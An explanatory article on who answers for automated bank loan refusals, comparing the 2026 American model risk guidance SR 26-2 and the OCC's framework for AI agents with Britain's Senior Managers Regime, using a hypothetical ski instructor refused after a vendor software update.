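When software refuses a loan and no employee has reviewed the application, bank supervisors hold the bank responsible. They differ on who inside the bank should answer for the refusal. British rules can make a named executive personally liable. The main American guidance on models, which supervisors revised in April 2026, leaves each bank to assign responsibilities and does not mention boards or senior management.

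### One refusal and seven parties

Suppose the applicant for the $15,000 loan is a ski instructor who earns nothing from May to October. The bank buys software from an outside vendor to read applicants' income records. In March the vendor updates the software, and the new version treats months without pay as missing data. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated default risk of seasonal workers. The instructor's estimated risk rises from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent, above the cutoff of 6, so the bank refuses her the loan.

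Nobody at the bank judged her application, but seven parties had a part in the result. An examiner, who inspects banks for a supervisor, could reasonably ask each for different evidence:

| Party | Part in the refusal | What it should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Chose the data and built the model | The model's purpose, its test results and the applicants it handles badly |
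| Validator | Checked the developer's work | Independent tests, and what happened to the faults they revealed |
| Business owner | Uses the model and set the cutoff | Why the cutoff is 6 per cent, and how refusals changed after each update |
| Vendor | Changed the income software | What it changed, and when it told the bank |
| Officer | Sent the refusal | That the letter gave the real reasons, and that she passed on any objection |
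| Senior management | Approved the system and paid for its controls | Who owns each part, what problems they heard about and what they did |
| Board | Oversees senior management | The reports it received on important models, and the questions it asked |

The officer cannot show that the refusal was right, because she had neither the information nor the authority to change it. But if three seasonal workers call her in the same week, she may be the first at the bank to notice the pattern. She needs a way to report it to someone who can correct the software.

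### The American guidance on models

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 26-2, covers the first four parties in some detail. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

SR 26-2 sets no binding requirements. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance describes a well-run bank as one that ranks its models by their purpose and how much business depends on them, and examines the important ones more rigorously. Such a bank normally validates a model before first using it, then compares its predictions with outcomes and watches for changes in customers, data and markets.

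The bank might detect the fault in the ski instructor's case by monitoring the data for changes. It would not detect the fault by comparing predictions with outcomes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The agencies also want what they call effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. A validator who finds the income fault but can only file a report lacks the influence this requires. The bank should name the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model.

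The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced SR 26-2, says that it replaces guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, describes the new version as preserving the core of the old framework while being less prescriptive. That is fair as far as validation and effective challenge are concerned, but several changes affect who answers for a decision:

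| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Board and senior management | Establish and oversee the framework | No mention |
| Overrides | Evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |

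Under the 2011 guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, was a sign that the model might need rebuilding. Banks can still check for this, but examiners can no longer cite a passage that recommends it. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

### Systems outside the guidance

SR 26-2 applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes fixed rules not based on such theory. It therefore covers the model that estimated the instructor's risk at 6.3 per cent but not a program that refuses everyone who earns less than $20,000, although that program gives staff just as little discretion. The 6 per cent cutoff is also a simple rule, but the agencies count losses from decisions based on a model's output as model risk, so the bank should still be able to justify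 the cutoff.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other machine learning. If a language model extracted an income figure from the instructor's bank statements and passed it to a conventional scoring model, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the language model, even if the language model caused the mistake. The agencies expect the bank to deal with whatever the guidance leaves out through its general risk management.

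Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems themselves. There is a reasonable case for treating these systems separately, since validators can't use the tests they run on a fixed equation for a system that answers the same question differently each time. But the systems would then need their own guidance, and in April the agencies had none to offer. According to KPMG, the agencies planned to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

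SR 26-2 recommends fresh analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. A bank that follows this advice should count withdrawing its underwriters' authority to disagree with a model as such an extension, even though a log of software updates would not show the change. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, made a similar point in 2024. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that he described AI moving from supplying inputs, to working as a co-pilot, to acting as an agent, and that he wanted clear controls between the stages because weak controls become much more dangerous as AI moves through them.

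### Responsibility for a vendor's mistake

The bank cannot answer an examiner by blaming the vendor. The same three American agencies said in joint guidance in June 2023 that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and comply with the law. The bank may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract, but it still has to put things right with the instructor and the supervisor.

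This responsibility is hard to meet if the vendor keeps its methods secret. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but still recommends that someone validate the product and that the bank monitor its performance. The bank could do much of this without the code. It could keep 1,000 old applications, run them through each new version of the software and compare the estimates. With the March update, it could have seen every seasonal worker's estimate rise by half a point before it refused anybody.

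A firm can run that test only if it knows an update is coming. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists contract terms that the OCC now encourages banks to consider, including advance notice of material changes, responsibility for model errors, and the right to test or restrict the product. Most British firms in the 2026 survey relied on vendors' assurances, which would not have revealed the fault because the vendor presumably believed its software worked.

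### The OCC's framework for AI agents

On 4 November 2026 the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The framework therefore covers software that banks already use. It mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

The framework is for examiners, but it also lets banks know what examiners may ask. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that departing from it is not in itself grounds for a formal finding.

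The OCC judges risk by what a system can do and how bad a mistake would be. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next, "High". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC sets no fixed controls for each tier, but higher-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and stronger human oversight.

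These tiers give a bank a reason to add a human signature. If an underwriter signs each refusal, the bank can describe its system as assisted underwriting and argue for the lower tier, even if she never changes a decision. The OCC seems alert to this. The National Law Review reports that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does, and that clicking a button is not enough. According to Crowell & Moring, a bank may therefore need records of approvals and interventions to prove the oversight was real.

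### Better Markets' criticism

Later that month, Better Markets argued that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaints that the framework does not address AI refusing creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

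The complaint about unexplained refusals is only partly right. Legal 500 notes that one factor in a bank's rating of a system's risk is whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for the notice that American law requires after a refusal. The OCC states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. In August, Better Markets itself wrote that existing law already demands specific and accurate reasons, and urged regulators to enforce it. The disagreement is over how firmly supervisors should check. The framework makes explanation one consideration among several. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

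The criticism is stronger when applied to boards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) shows that under the framework, the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities, but are not required to. SR 26-2 dropped the subject of boards altogether, so neither document plainly states that the board answers for a model's decisions.

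The alleged inconsistency also has some basis. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they will accept) for it. Yet according to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests that the board may set one. An optional risk appetite does not contradict the rest, but two examiners could easily reach different conclusions about a bank without one.

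### Personal responsibility in Britain

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, assigns responsibility to individual managers before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of her areas of responsibility. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in one of them, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can penalise her personally. The regulator must prove that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. She can be penalised even if she did not make the decision herself, so the regime still applies when software made it.

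In 2023 the PRA used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly. The case did not involve AI or credit decisions, but an executive who buys a scoring model is in a similar position.

If the ski instructor's bank were British, the liability of its head of consumer lending would depend on what she had arranged and what she knew. A software error alone would not make her liable. If a report in April showed a jump in refusals of seasonal workers and she did nothing until September, she would find it hard to claim that she had acted reasonably. The regulator would have a different task if the reports never separated seasonal workers from other applicants, because it would have to show that a reasonable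 manager would have asked for that breakdown.

The regime's main limitation for applicants is that executives are liable under it only when a financial rule is broken, and a mistaken refusal does not always break one. Since May 2024, the PRA has also expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for overall model risk, which is more specific than anything in SR 26-2.

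### More checks or clearer accountability

Regulators disagreed in 2026 about how useful it is to keep a human in the loop. Officials at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, wanted people to check more of what AI does. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, says that people should check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. She argues that more complex models need more human control so that banks can explain the results to customers and regulators.

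The EBA wants some uses scrutinised more closely than others. Alain Otaegui of the EBA says banks may automate identity checks and fraud detection to a high degree, as long as they keep a minimum level of "human on the loop". The OCC uses that phrase for a person who monitors a system while it runs and can intervene, rather than one who approves each output first.

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubted that having a human in the loop works as a means of control. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

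The EBA's extra checks achieve more when each checker sees something new. Suppose three employees check an application and each catches 30 per cent of errors. If they catch errors independently, together they catch about 66 per cent. But if all three look at the same score and the same recorded facts, the second and third will mostly miss what the first missed, and the total may stay close to 30 per cent.

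An employee could spot the months missing from the software's record of the ski instructor's income by comparing it with her payslips, but not by checking the final estimate, which shows only 6.3 per cent. So Merkeviciute is right that checking at the end is not enough, but one well-informed check where the income data enters would be better than more signatures later. The experiments on bankers and lay people, who saw only recorded facts, support this.

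The case for overall accountability is that an executive can fix the software for every seasonal worker, while a reviewer who catches the mistake fixes one application. But to find the fault, the executive still needs people to examine at least a sample of individual cases and report to her. The two positions therefore differ mostly over whether people should examine cases before or after decisions take effect. For small consumer loans, checking samples and complaints afterwards is probably a better use of the same staff. Mortgages are large and rare enough to justify a careful check beforehand.

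### Controls that let others check

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision that nobody can reconstruct. For each refusal, a bank should log the data, the model version, the estimate, the cutoff, the reasons given and any change an employee made. It should also keep earlier attempts at entering the data. The study of loan officers who re-entered data is good evidence that logs can expose manipulation, but it does not show that keeping logs improves lending, which depends on whether anyone reads them.

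If a bank's staff cannot override the system, an override rate is useless and the bank has to monitor the decisions themselves. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month, 400 of them from seasonal workers, and the March update causes 30 of those 400 to be wrongly refused. If the bank normally approves 60 per cent of all applicants, the overall approval rate falls by 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice because the rate typically changes by about 0.7 points from month to month by chance. Among seasonal workers, approvals fall from 70 to 62.5 per cent, more than twice the typical chance variation of about 3.3 points.

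The arithmetic is sound, but choosing which groups to watch takes judgment. A bank that didn't think to watch seasonal workers would miss the change, and one that watched 200 groups would get several false alarms every month.

A bank can fall back on manual underwriting only if it has enough people to do it. If an underwriter takes half an hour over each file and works 150 hours a month, 10,000 applications a month would need about 33 underwriters. A bank that has kept only five could handle 15 per cent of them. Car lenders faced the same constraint when the pandemic began. A written plan may not show the shortage, so the bank should occasionally run part of its lending by hand for a day. No study in lending has shown how much such rehearsals help, but they would at least show how many files the staff can process.

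Someone also needs the authority to suspend a model and a rule for when to do so. Knight Capital's technicians had the authority but no such rule. The OCC's framework suggests circuit breakers, restricted permissions and ways to stop an agent, because an agent can take harmful actions without any technical fault. The evidence for these controls comes mainly from accidents, which show what can happen without them but not how often they would prevent harm.

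In lending, a complete shutdown also harms borrowers, as it did small businesses when online lenders stopped making offers in March 2020. The ski instructor's bank could suspend only its automatic refusals of seasonal workers and let the approvals continue. An underwriter would then have to review about 150 applications a month. That would take 75 hours, which even a bank with five underwriters could manage. The person who can order the suspension should not have a sales target, and the officer who takes the complaints should know how to reach her.
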